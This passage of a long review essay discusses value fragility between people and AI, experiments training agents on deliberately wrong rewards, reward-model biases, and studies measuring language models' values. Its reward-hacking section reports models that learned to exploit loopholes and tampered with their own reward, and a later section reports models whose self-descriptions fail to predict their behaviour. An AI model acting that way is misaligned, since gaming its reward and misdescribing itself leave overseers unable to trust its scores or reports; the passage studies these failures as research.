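Carlsmith asks which of Yudkowsky's reasons for fearing a machine with slightly wrong values don't also apply to people. Yudkowsky considers it fatal to lose boredom or contact with reality, yet some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition or perfect simulations. Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, expects the first AI minds to be messy, with final goals that depend on how they happen to resolve their inner conflicts. Carlsmith thinks this describes human minds quite well. Yudkowsky's point that reality corrects false beliefs but not strange goals also holds for people.

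If any small difference in values would ruin the future, each person can trust only themselves with it, and only until a book or a love affair slightly changes their values. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion, and he expects that a great many people would create a far better future than a machine that fills the universe with paperclips. But he thinks that anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to change one of the argument's premises or show that people have something in common that machines lack.

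The argument conflates the claim that small differences between people survive however long they reflect with the claim that small differences in their final values ruin the future under strong optimization. If reflection brought Ana and Ben to the same values, it wouldn't matter how fragile those values were. If they still differed slightly after reflection, they would be safe from each other as long as small differences did little harm.

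In Carlsmith's hardest example for an optimist, classical utilitarians who agree about almost everything might split into groups with slightly different ideas of the best possible pleasure. Such small differences need not destroy most of a future's value, although he quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that the value falls off rapidly if someone starts to alter an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness. Suppose one group weights calm at 51 and delight at 49, another does the opposite, and each additional unit of either experience adds as much value as the last. If the first group fills the universe with calm, the second still gets 49/51, or 96 percent, of the value it would get from a universe full of delight. The second group loses nearly everything only if it finds the first group's favourite experience nearly worthless, and in that case the two groups care about different things,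 even though both use the word "pleasure".

Fragility can also be one-sided. If Kofi wants at least one meeting hall in the universe and Petra wants as many as possible, Petra's ideal future satisfies him, but his doesn't satisfy her. A person who cares only about preventing suffering would accept a universe full of grey buttons.

### A future whose value is a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how many of the futures humanity could reach, if it avoids extinction, are nearly as good as the best. They set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of a "best feasible" future, roughly the best in ten thousand, at 1. A future is mostly great if its value is above 0.5. To find a future's value, they compare getting it for certain with a gamble between a best feasible future and extinction. The value is the probability of the best feasible future that makes the two options equally good.

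Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia" where, at any time, a hundred billion happy people are free to live as they like, at peace and surrounded by restored nature. They doubt that this future would be mostly great, although most people would say it is. The society could still be much smaller than it should be, treat conscious software as property, or misunderstand what makes a life go well. They suggest giving a future a score above 0 and below 1 on each such issue, then multiplying the scores.

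One footnote gives the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. Raising the third score to 0.95 would increase the product about 32-fold, to 0.67.

They also consider futures whose value is the product of several scores, each an independent random number between 0 and 1. With five scores, the average future is worth about 0.03, while the best in a thousand is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.6 percent of futures are worth at least half as much as the best in a thousand.

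But an agent who cares about every factor wouldn't set them at random. Suppose each factor is proportional to the share of resources the agent spends on it, so the best plan is to split the resources equally.

| Shares spent on five factors (%) | Value compared with the best plan |
|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100% |
| 30, 20, 20, 20, 10 | 75% |
| 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 28% |
| 25, 25, 25, 25, 0 | 0% |

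When scores are multiplied together, omitting one value therefore reduces the total to zero, while moderate reweighting lowers it only a little. Very unequal shares can still take the future below the halfway mark. Moorhouse and MacAskill's random scores describe a world in which nobody makes serious, coordinated efforts to bring about the best outcome, so they aren't an estimate of what a powerful agent with all the human concerns would do.

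The model has other weaknesses. Because every factor is positive, it can't represent a future worse than extinction, such as one where people spread suffering across the galaxies. Allowing negative factors wouldn't help, since two scores of −0.9 multiply to 0.81, and a future that is terrible in two ways would count as good. (Moorhouse and MacAskill do consider futures worse than extinction elsewhere in the essay.) The result also depends on how finely someone divides the issues. With five random factors, the median future is worth about 2 percent of the best in a thousand. With ten, it is worth about 0.1 percent, even if the extra factors come only from splitting old ones in two.

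### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view fussy if it counts very few likely futures as mostly great, and easygoing if it counts many. They argue that most plausible views are fussy, for different reasons.

If a view holds that value grows in proportion to resources without limit, scale alone makes that view fussy, or hard to satisfy. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value. To achieve most of that value, civilization would have to settle the other galaxies and also use them well. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of resources to be far better than almost all others.

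An upper limit on value seems like the natural way to make a view easygoing, but its effect depends heavily on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose $x$ units of good are worth $v(x) = 1 - e^{-x/2}$, which never exceeds 1, and $x$ units of bad are worth $-v(x)$. One future has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another has 5 of good and none of bad. If a view applies the limit to good and bad separately, the first future is worth 0.99 − 0.39 = 0.60 and the second 0.92. If it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, the first is worth 0.99 and the second 0.92. So two people who share every concern and weight can still disagree about which future is better.

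The separate method, which values goods and bads separately before subtracting, makes people extremely strict about bad things. If a single star system of common-sense utopia gets at least halfway to the upper limit of value, then a single star system of misery gets at least halfway to the lower limit. A civilization spread across all reachable stars would then fall short of mostly great if it contained that much misery. A footnote compares this to a world with $400 trillion of wealth spending less than a ten-millionth of a cent on bad things. Subtracting bads from goods first gives a more easygoing view, but it also has a strange consequence. If a million galaxies of good exactly cancel a million galaxies of bad, adding one small utopia turns a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

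A future can fall short of the best without being bad, and Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that many such futures would be wonderful in absolute terms. Yet on a view with constant returns, a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Most people would find that absurd. If Ben's future were worth a millionth of Ana's ideal, she might still be delighted to live in it, but she would have nothing if a machine killed everyone.

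### Dividing the universe

An agent with mixed aims might leave room for other people's values simply by following its own. Suppose Ana divides resources between ordinary human life, $x$, and some grand project, $y$, and values the result as

$$V = 10\ln x + 0.01\,y$$

With 100 units, Ana spends everything on ordinary life, and nobody would guess that she had a grand project. With a million, she spends 1,000 on ordinary life and 999,000 on the project. If Ben values ordinary life the same way and has a different project, they look identical today but would fill almost the whole universe with different things. Both futures would still contain the same 1,000 units of ordinary life, so someone with no grand project would lose very little in either, while Ana might regard most of Ben's universe as wasted.

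An agent with mixed aims won't necessarily divide its resources among them. If it gets constant returns, it spends everything on its top concern, and other people get a share only if they can bargain for one.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion to *No Easy Eutopia*, is optimistic about some of these bargains. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a few are total utilitarians, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they want. Two groups with different aims could also create things that both value, such as beings blissful enough for one group and wise enough for the other. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* recommends democracy, trade and global governance to encourage compromise between opposed ideologies.

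Similar values don't always make agreement easier. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both think worship matters most but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment. Annie can probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship serves both gods. Two groups that each want as much matter as possible put to their own particular use may also find nothing to trade. Bargaining also invites threats, since someone who doesn't care about animals can threaten to mistreat them unless someone who does care pays. Forethought warns that, on views that weigh bad things heavily, carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the future's value.

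Diminishing returns might make people more generous as they grow richer, since another yacht adds little to a billionaire's life. Billionaires' current giving offers weak support for this. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of those earnings. Carlsmith adds that if people are safe because their desires can eventually be satisfied, developers could try to give machines desires that can be satisfied too.

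### Reflection and the balance of power

As a counterargument to its own case, AI Impacts suggests that people might agree on good outcomes after enough reflection. Forethought thinks they are unlikely to agree closely enough. People agree today about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any goal, and they have reflected very little so far. Their views could diverge with more reflection, just as two walkers who leave the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, people might discover them and not care. If there are no such truths, people would have to make the same choices on a great many open questions, such as which experiences are best and how to trade one good against another.

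MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. He raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 percent because of the arguments about convergence and trade. These numbers are personal judgements, but the change shows how much the future's value depends on whether people with different values come to agree or trade with each other.

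*Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, an online discussion of the essays, contrasts two views of AI that follow Alexander's pattern. Some people think a great future must remain recognizably human in its values, while others hope for a "worthy successor" unlike humanity. Both groups want to prevent an obvious AI catastrophe, but they might disagree profoundly about what should come next.

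Carlsmith suspects that much of the danger in these thought experiments comes from making one agent a dictator. People have always had different values, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and other checks keep anyone from reshaping the world alone. If two people each expected the other's ideal future to be worthless, both would have a reason to seize control first, so believing that value is fragile could cause conflict.

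Values still matter when power is balanced. Carlsmith points out that a world shared by machines that want staples and machines that want thumbtacks may have no place for people. One reader of his essay objects that adding powerful agents with different values can't always be bad, because population growth does the same. Each person had a larger share of power when the world held 800 million people, but the reader doubts that a selfish person would be better off in that world than in one with 8 billion. He extends the point to AI systems somewhat more capable than people, but says it could fail if they were warlike, stood outside human culture, or formed a coalition against humans.

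## Training experiments with deliberately wrong rewards

Researchers can train a small AI system on a reward they know to be wrong and see what happens as the system becomes more capable. Pan and colleagues did this in 2022 with nine faulty rewards in four simulated tasks. Their agents were simple neural networks with hand-written rewards, whereas developers now train far larger systems that mostly learn from automatic scores. The study is still useful because the researchers knew exactly what was wrong with each reward.

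### Nine wrong rewards

For each task, Pan and colleagues defined a true reward and one or more faulty versions of it. They trained agents only on a faulty version, then scored their behaviour by the true reward. They repeated this with networks of different sizes, the largest having between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. In some tasks they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's control or the quality of its information. The last column of the table shows whether the true reward fell as agents became more capable.

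| Task | What was wrong with the reward | Type of error | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalized acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalized lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalized harm to health too little | Misweighting | No |
| Video game | Gave smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Used average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes |
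| Blood sugar | Used health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes |
| Pandemic | Left out political cost | Ontological | Yes |
| Video game | Added a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No |
| Traffic | Measured speed only near a junction | Scope | Yes |

The true reward decreased in one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the only scope error. This is weak evidence that wrong weights do less harm than wrong concerns. If four of the eight misweightings and ontological errors would have done harm whatever their type, assigning the two labels at random, four of each, would still put at least three of the harmful cases in the ontological group 24 percent of the time.

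One of the misweightings counted as harmless did harm in another test. When Pan and colleagues trained the video-game agent for longer on a reward that gave smooth movement too little weight, the true reward rose at first and then fell. If that case counts as harmful, two of the four misweightings did harm, against three of four in the comparison group. Labels assigned at random would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction half the time. The traffic results are also less clear than the table suggests. The researchers classed 7 of 10 agents as problematic for one traffic misweighting and 9 of 12 for the other. They judged agents relative to one another, so this doesn't contradict the table, but it does mean that a "No" in the last column doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

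The ontological group also mixes different kinds of error. The two rewards that substituted one quantity for another did harm, and so did the one that omitted a concern, but the one that added a concern did not. The study has only one pure omission and one pure addition, too few to compare them.

Pan and colleagues also didn't try to make their misweightings as large as their other errors. Size matters because an agent that gives health half its proper weight should do less damage than one that gives it a hundredth. A fairer comparison would take one concern, such as political cost, and lower its weight in steps from its true value to zero. If omitting a concern is different in kind from underweighting it, the damage should jump at the last step.

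### How the failures happened

In the traffic simulation, an AI system controls some of the cars on a highway and on the ramp leading to it. People want short commutes, but the faulty reward measures average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the ramp cars into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the ramp cars.

To see why this earns a higher reward, consider an invented example in which 19 cars are on the highway, one is waiting to join, and every trip is 2.4 kilometres long.

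| | Speed of the 19 cars | Speed of the ramp car | Average speed | Average commute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp car merges | 24 m/s | 24 m/s | 24.0 m/s | 100 seconds |
| Ramp car waits 10 minutes | 26 m/s | 0 m/s | 24.7 m/s | At least 118 seconds |

Average speed and commute time agree closely when every car is moving. But a stationary car can lower the average speed only by its own small share, while its commute keeps growing for as long as it waits. Pan and colleagues found that the change from merging to blocking was sudden as the neural networks grew, with little warning in the performance of smaller ones. They saw such sudden changes in four of the nine cases.

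The pandemic agent, whose faulty reward leaves out political cost, decides how strict social distancing should be. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals were under much strain, and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the public may resent strict rules when few people seem to be ill. Some people would call it good policy. When the researchers gave the agent better information by increasing random testing, the true reward fell only slightly. By the researchers' standard, the omission therefore made the outcome somewhat worse but left most of its value intact.

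The blood-sugar case depends even more on whose values count as true. The agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient and earns reward for lowering the risk of dangerous blood-sugar levels. The researchers scored the agent from the standpoint of a patient who can't afford much treatment and wants the lowest expected cost. They put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units of insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used so much insulin that the total cost rose, though a richer patient might have preferred them for the lower risk.

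Pan and colleagues rewarded a video-game pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible, then measured its ordinary game score. Larger networks shot less, but this invented concern about shooting didn't hurt their scores because it happened to encourage better flying, which earned points for passing checkpoints. A few agents, however, found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting anyone or making progress. The same concern could therefore be harmless or ruinous, depending on which strategies an agent discovered.

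A high correlation between the faulty reward and the true one did little to prevent harm. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation over 30 runs of each agent they checked. It was usually positive, even when training on the faulty reward did harm. Only the reward that replaced commute time with speed correlated negatively with the true one.

### Terrain the designer forgot

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) asks how a robot could allow for concerns its designer forgot to mention. In the paper's example, an engineer builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward doesn't penalize. If it takes the reward literally, it drives straight into the lava.

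Their solution is for the robot to treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. The robot assumes that she chose a reward that led to good behaviour on the maps she had in mind. If $w$ is a list of possible true weights on each kind of terrain, the robot judges how plausible that list is by

$$P(w \mid \text{Alice's reward}) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $\phi$ is how much of each terrain the robot crosses when it follows Alice's reward on the test maps, and $\beta$ is the robot's estimate of how good she is at designing rewards. $P(w)$ is the robot's prior belief about the weights, and $Z(w)$ corrects for weights that would make every route look good. The test maps contain no lava, so the weight on lava doesn't affect $w\cdot\phi$ or $Z(w)$. After seeing Alice's reward, the robot should therefore remain as uncertain about lava as it was before.

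Uncertainty alone won't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step and assigns equal probability to crossing the lava being worth −10, 0 or 10 points.

| Route | If lava is worth −10 | If 0 | If 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava, 4 steps | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| Around the lava, 8 steps | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximizes the average reward crosses the lava, like one that takes Alice's reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot choose the route with the best worst case. In simulations where lava covered 5 percent of the map, it entered the lava much less often than the literal robot did. It also avoided squares that one sensor identified as the target and another as grass. The two sensors had always agreed on the test maps, so Alice's reward couldn't show which one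 she cared about.

The method turns a missing concern into a known concern with an unknown weight, which works only if the robot can represent what is missing. In the simplest simulations, the robot already had a lava detector that Alice had forgotten to use. In harder ones, it had only 50 raw sensor readings, and it still avoided most of the lava because the readings there looked unusual. It did worse when software first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because some of the lava then looked like the target. Another drawback is that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a pot of gold.

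*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses a similar idea without inferring what the designer intended. The method reduces the weight of a reward wherever several copies of the agent, or simulated human raters, disagree about its value. Singha reports up to 93.6 percent fewer cases of agents exploiting a faulty reward in small grid worlds. But the method relies on rewards being most wrong where the estimates disagree most. If every rater forgot about lava, they would agree, and the agent would have no reason to be careful.

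### Noticing that a concern is missing

A person can correct a robot's movement by pushing its arm. If the robot's reward function includes the right considerations but weights them wrongly, the robot can learn the right weights from the push, whereas it may learn something false if the consideration behind the push is missing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot designed to tell these cases apart.

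Their robot assumes that people usually choose actions with a low cost by their own standards. The probability of an action $u$ is

$$P(u) \propto e^{-\beta\, C(u)}$$

where $C(u)$ is the action's cost under one guess about what the person cares about. A high $\beta$ means that the guess explains her behaviour well, and at $\beta = 0$ her behaviour looks random. Most earlier methods fixed $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate it.

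Suppose a robot arm carries coffee across a table, and its model of what people care about includes only keeping the cup away from a laptop and close to the table. A woman pushes the arm away from her body, which moves the cup nearer the laptop, for a penalty of 2, and higher above the table, for a penalty of 1. The accompanying table gives the probability that she would push the arm rather than leave it alone.

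| β | If she cares about the laptop | If she cares about the table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 12% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 5% |

Under either guess, the push is most probable when $\beta$ is 0, so the robot concludes that it doesn't understand her and leaves its weights nearly unchanged.

Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people who moved a real robot arm while it held a cup. When they steered around a laptop, a concern the robot's model included, the robot assigned high confidence to the right explanation in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a concern the model lacked, the robot assigned low confidence to every explanation. In a later study, 12 participants corrected the arm as it moved. If a correction involved a concern missing from the model, such as the angle of the cup, the arm's movements were significantly closer to the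 desired ones than those of a robot that learned from every push. If the model already included the relevant concern, the two methods did about equally well.

In practice, a robot can explain a correction when it has given a concern the wrong weight, but not when it lacks the concern altogether. This difference disappears when the missing concern leads to the same behavior as one the robot already has. From another starting position, some people who were protecting their clothes also moved the cup away from the laptop, and the robot became confident that they were protecting the laptop. It would have needed more varied demonstrations to find its mistake, just as an observer would need to see more than football clubs to learn that the friendless machine doesn't care about friendship.

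Low confidence can also be a false alarm. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup near the table, most lowered it gradually, while the robot's model predicted that they would lower it at once. The model already included closeness to the table, but it still explained their movements poorly. A more flexible model can usually explain any single correction, so it would take many more corrections to show that none of its explanations fits them all.

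### Concerns that reward models pick up

A reward model trained on people's choices between answers can come to reward features that no designer chose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* attributes this to compressing many human concerns into a single score. The score captures easily detected features, such as length, better than subtle ones, such as concision. The same process can thus leave out something people value and add something no designer chose.

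In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. They used a language model to make answers longer, more list-like, more jargon-heavy, more flattering or vaguer. They then rewrote the originals too, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both answers. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers compared the majority verdict with the choices of four reward models and of three commercial language models used as judges.

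Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases. Models preferred answers with lists 89.5 percent of the time, but the reward models disagreed with people about lists in only about 15 percent of cases, so people mostly shared that preference. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. On average, more of a feature correlated at 0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The models were rewarding something that people, if anything, slightly disliked, which fits a concern people don't have better than a human concern given too much weight.

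The training data suggest where these preferences came from. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons behind the four reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time, perhaps because experts use jargon and also know more. Suppose a reward model explained this entirely by a liking for jargon. Its score for an answer with jargon would be higher by

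$$\ln\frac{0.544}{0.456} \approx 0.18$$

Ideal training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, so a penalty strength of $\lambda = 0.05$ would multiply the odds of the answer with jargon over an equally good plain one by about 34. Training can therefore turn a faint pattern in people's choices into a strong habit.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent by adding training examples in which the exaggerated answer was marked as the worse one. The models did about as well as before on a standard test.

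### What happens when developers remove one

Developers tend to correct such features one at a time as they find them, according to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), which lists bold text, links and emojis among the things that human raters and reward models favour. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that removing one unwanted concern can strengthen another. They trained a small language model with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

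$$r' = r - k\,\frac{n}{100}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up an answer. They ran the training four times for each value of $k$ (0, 4 and 8). The penalty made answers shorter, as intended. It also made the model express more confidence and give fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions, though its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change.

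A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model adds up quality, length and confidence, but people care only about quality.

| Answer | Quality | Length | Confidence | Reward | Reward without length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and careful | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Short and careful | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Short and overconfident | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

With the original reward, the language model gives the long, careful answer, and the only harm from the invented concern with length is that people spend some extra time reading. When developers correct the reward by removing length, it contains fewer invented concerns, but the overconfident answer now scores highest and quality falls from 3 to 1.

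Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction of a reward's bias from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set. The harm appears only in the answers the language model gives after training on the corrected reward. None of the 30 published works they reviewed on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to show that its correction had worked. They recommend using the corrected reward to train the model or select answers, then measuring several features of the results along with their accuracy.

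In some experiments, researchers train language models in settings deliberately made easy to exploit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes one in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes. Learning to exploit the easy ones made the models more likely to exploit later ones, and some tampered with their own reward without being trained to. Taylor and colleagues similarly found that models trained on minor exploits found new ones in unfamiliar tasks. These models may have come to value a high score for its own sake, which would be an invented concern much broader than a preference for jargon. They may also have learned only a habit of looking for loopholes. To tell the difference, an experimenter could give them a task in which the loophole takes more work than an honest solution and earns a slightly higher score. A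 model that valued the score would still use the loophole, while one that had only learned to take shortcuts would solve the task honestly.

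## What studies of language models show about missing and invented concerns

Researchers who deliberately train a small agent on a wrong reward know what the error is. Nobody knows this about the language models people use every day, because developers combine many reward signals and can't list everything a model learns from them. Researchers have to infer a model's values from what it writes and does. Most measure where a model falls on a human scale, such as how much weight it gives to security, and fewer test whether human scales describe its values at all.

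### Value systems built from the models' own words

In *Beyond Human Norms*, Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) applied the lexical method to language models and called their version ValueLex. They asked more than 30 models, run with different settings to make 525 "respondents", for the words that best described their values. The answers contained 43,884 words but only 197 different ones. The researchers grouped words that tended to appear in the same answers or had similar meanings, which produced three dimensions: competence (words such as accuracy and efficiency), character (such as empathy and patience) and integrity (such as fairness and transparency).

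These three dimensions overlap with Schwartz's ten values, but hedonism, tradition and two of the moral foundations, loyalty and sanctity, hardly featured. The dimensions also didn't conflict with each other, unlike some of the values in Schwartz's circle. If the word lists reflect what guides the models, several human concerns are missing.

A simpler explanation is that the models gave something like a job description. A surgeon who is asked about her values at work might mention precision and confidentiality but not her children. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the ValueLex words omitted achievement, self-direction and hedonism, but that all three appeared when models gave advice. In one answer, for example, a model expressed the belief that art should bring joy rather than financial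 stress. This doesn't quite match Schwartz's hedonism, which is pleasure for oneself, because the advice concerned someone else's pleasure.

The lack of conflict may also come from the method. A model that lists its best qualities probably won't name two opposing ones in the same answer or leave out a compatible one. When Ye and colleagues used the ValueLex word counts to work out how Schwartz's ten values relate to one another, most of the results contradicted his circle.

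Ye and colleagues' own method starts with text that models have already produced. One language model picks out statements that express a value, another names the value, and a third scores how strongly each tested model supports it. Removing near-duplicates left 123 values. They tested 33 models with 21 different instructions each, counted each of the 693 combinations as a subject, and found five factors.

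| Factor | Typical values | Strongest correlation with one of Schwartz's ten |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | equity, empathy, teamwork | benevolence, 0.65 |
| Risk-taking | challenge, boldness, adventure | security, −0.78 |
| Rule-following | realism, order, responsibility | security, 0.62 |
| Self-competence | confidence, impact, proactivity | achievement, 0.66 |
| Rationality | objectivity, evidence, logic | universalism, 0.47 |

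Ye and colleagues take the last row as a sign that models' values diverge from people's. But people also value evidence and logic, so a low correlation with Schwartz's values may only mean that his list has a gap. The five factors also form a circle, as Schwartz's values do, and risk-taking opposes rule-following much as stimulation opposes security among people.

The comparison with Schwartz's values is less independent than it looks. Of the 21 instructions, 19 told the model to desire one of Schwartz's refined values, such as an exciting life or obedience to rules, one told it to care about animals, and only one was neutral. So 660 of the 693 subjects were models instructed to express a human value, and the factors partly reflect similarities among those instructions.

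The five factors fit the models' answers better than Schwartz's ten values, with a comparative fit index of 0.68 against 0.23. Both scores are far below the usual target of 0.95, and on another measure of fit the five factors did slightly worse than the ten values. The ten values were also at a disadvantage because software had assigned the 123 words to them by similarity of meaning. Neither result is good evidence for dimensions that people lack.

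### Human questionnaires answered by models

Human questionnaires often lose their structure when models fill them in. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026), 56 models answered a 300-item personality questionnaire, and the researchers compared them with 20,993 people. For each trait, some items are worded so that agreement means more of it ("I worry about things") and others so that agreement means less ("I keep my cool"). If $f$ and $r$ are a respondent's average answers to the two kinds of item on a scale from 1 to 5, then

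$$\text{trait} = 3 + \frac{f-r}{2}, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{f+r}{2} - 3$$

A worrier who answers 5 and 1 has a trait score of 5 and no bias. A model that answers 5 to both has a trait score of 3, the middle of the scale, and a bias of 2. If the questionnaire included only the first kind of item, the worrier and the model would look equally anxious.

Bias accounted for 9 to 16 percent of the variation between human respondents, depending on the trait, and 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models. Five models gave the same number to all 300 items. More capable models had less bias but still had some. Meyer and colleagues tested personality and attitudes to risk, not values, but questionnaires about values may be more prone to this bias because respondents mostly rate how much each thing matters. Subtracting a respondent's average from each answer removes a constant bias, but it would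 leave no profile for a model that gave every item the same number.

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports that 50 models answering 45 questionnaires differed mainly along one dimension. The questionnaires covered many subjects, so a general style of answering could explain this more easily than a single concern relevant to all of them. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers can't interpret a model's score as they would a person's without first checking that the test measures the same thing in both, a property called measurement invariance. It finds that a personality test lacks this property.

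In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, the largest comparison so far, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each of 106 models 150,000 queries and placed the answers on Schwartz's ten value dimensions, alongside about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey. The models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range. Nine of the twelve models in the main closed-source table were closest to the rarest of five human types, which makes up about a tenth of people and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

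A high score on stimulation does not rule out Yudkowsky's best-known worry, a mind that never gets bored. Stimulation was one of the three values that changed most when Zhang and colleagues described different situations in the prompt, and an answer about wanting new experiences does not reveal what a model would do if it could repeat one excellent experience forever. The study also used ten fixed dimensions, so it could score a model that cared about grey buttons without detecting that concern.

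### Values in conversations and in forced choices

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, identified 3,307 values that Claude stated or displayed in 308,210 conversations from ordinary use. They sorted these into five broad categories: practical, epistemic (concerning knowledge), social, protective and personal.

A count in the thousands doesn't mean that Claude has thousands of separate concerns, just as splitting Schwartz's ten values into nineteen didn't give people nine new ones. Many of the values also depended on the subject, with healthy boundaries coming up in advice about relationships and historical accuracy in answers about controversial events. Any competent adviser would mention them there, whatever else the adviser cared about. The conversations in which Claude resisted a user, often to prevent harm, are more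 informative because they show Claude putting something ahead of the user's request.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether the choices fitted a single utility function. Such a function gives each outcome a score, and the model prefers the outcome with the higher score. No utility function fits a model that prefers a clinic to a garden, a garden to a meeting hall, and a meeting hall to a clinic. The choices of more capable models fitted better, and the researchers concluded that value systems emerge as models become more capable.

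But a forced choice hides indifference. If a model always picks the option labeled A and the researcher asks every question in both orders, the model picks each outcome half the time, just as it would if it had weighed the two and found them equal. Meyer and colleagues warn that label biases can distort choice tasks. They also found less response bias in more capable models, so part of the growing coherence could come from choices depending more on the content of the options. Ye and colleagues also describe forced-choice self-reports as unreliable for AI systems.

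Even perfectly coherent choices wouldn't reveal the concerns behind them. A model that chooses a town with football clubs may value friendship, or it may value only health. Offering towns that are good for one but not the other would help, but only for concerns that the researcher thought to vary.

### Saying one thing and doing another

A model can name a concern it doesn't have. A machine that doesn't value friendship could still put it at the top of a list of its values, because the human lists it learned from usually include friendship. A better test of a model's values is whether its descriptions of itself predict how it behaves.

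For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five stable factors, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. He then collected 2,500 answers to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them on the same five qualities.

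On average, the correlation between a model's description of itself and people's ratings of its behaviour was only 0.09. People's ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with ratings by other language models, so they weren't just noise. For guardedness, which people rated most reliably, the correlation with self-description was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but a model's description of its own verbosity hardly predicted how many words it wrote (0.12).

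Twenty-five models are too few to measure any one of these correlations precisely, and the five factors are styles of answering rather than values. Still, a model's statement that it values honesty is unlikely to be better evidence than its statement that it is cautious. Asking another model to check may not help either. Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. Contreras warns that a test relying only on the models' ratings would have looked successful.

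### A model that flattered its users

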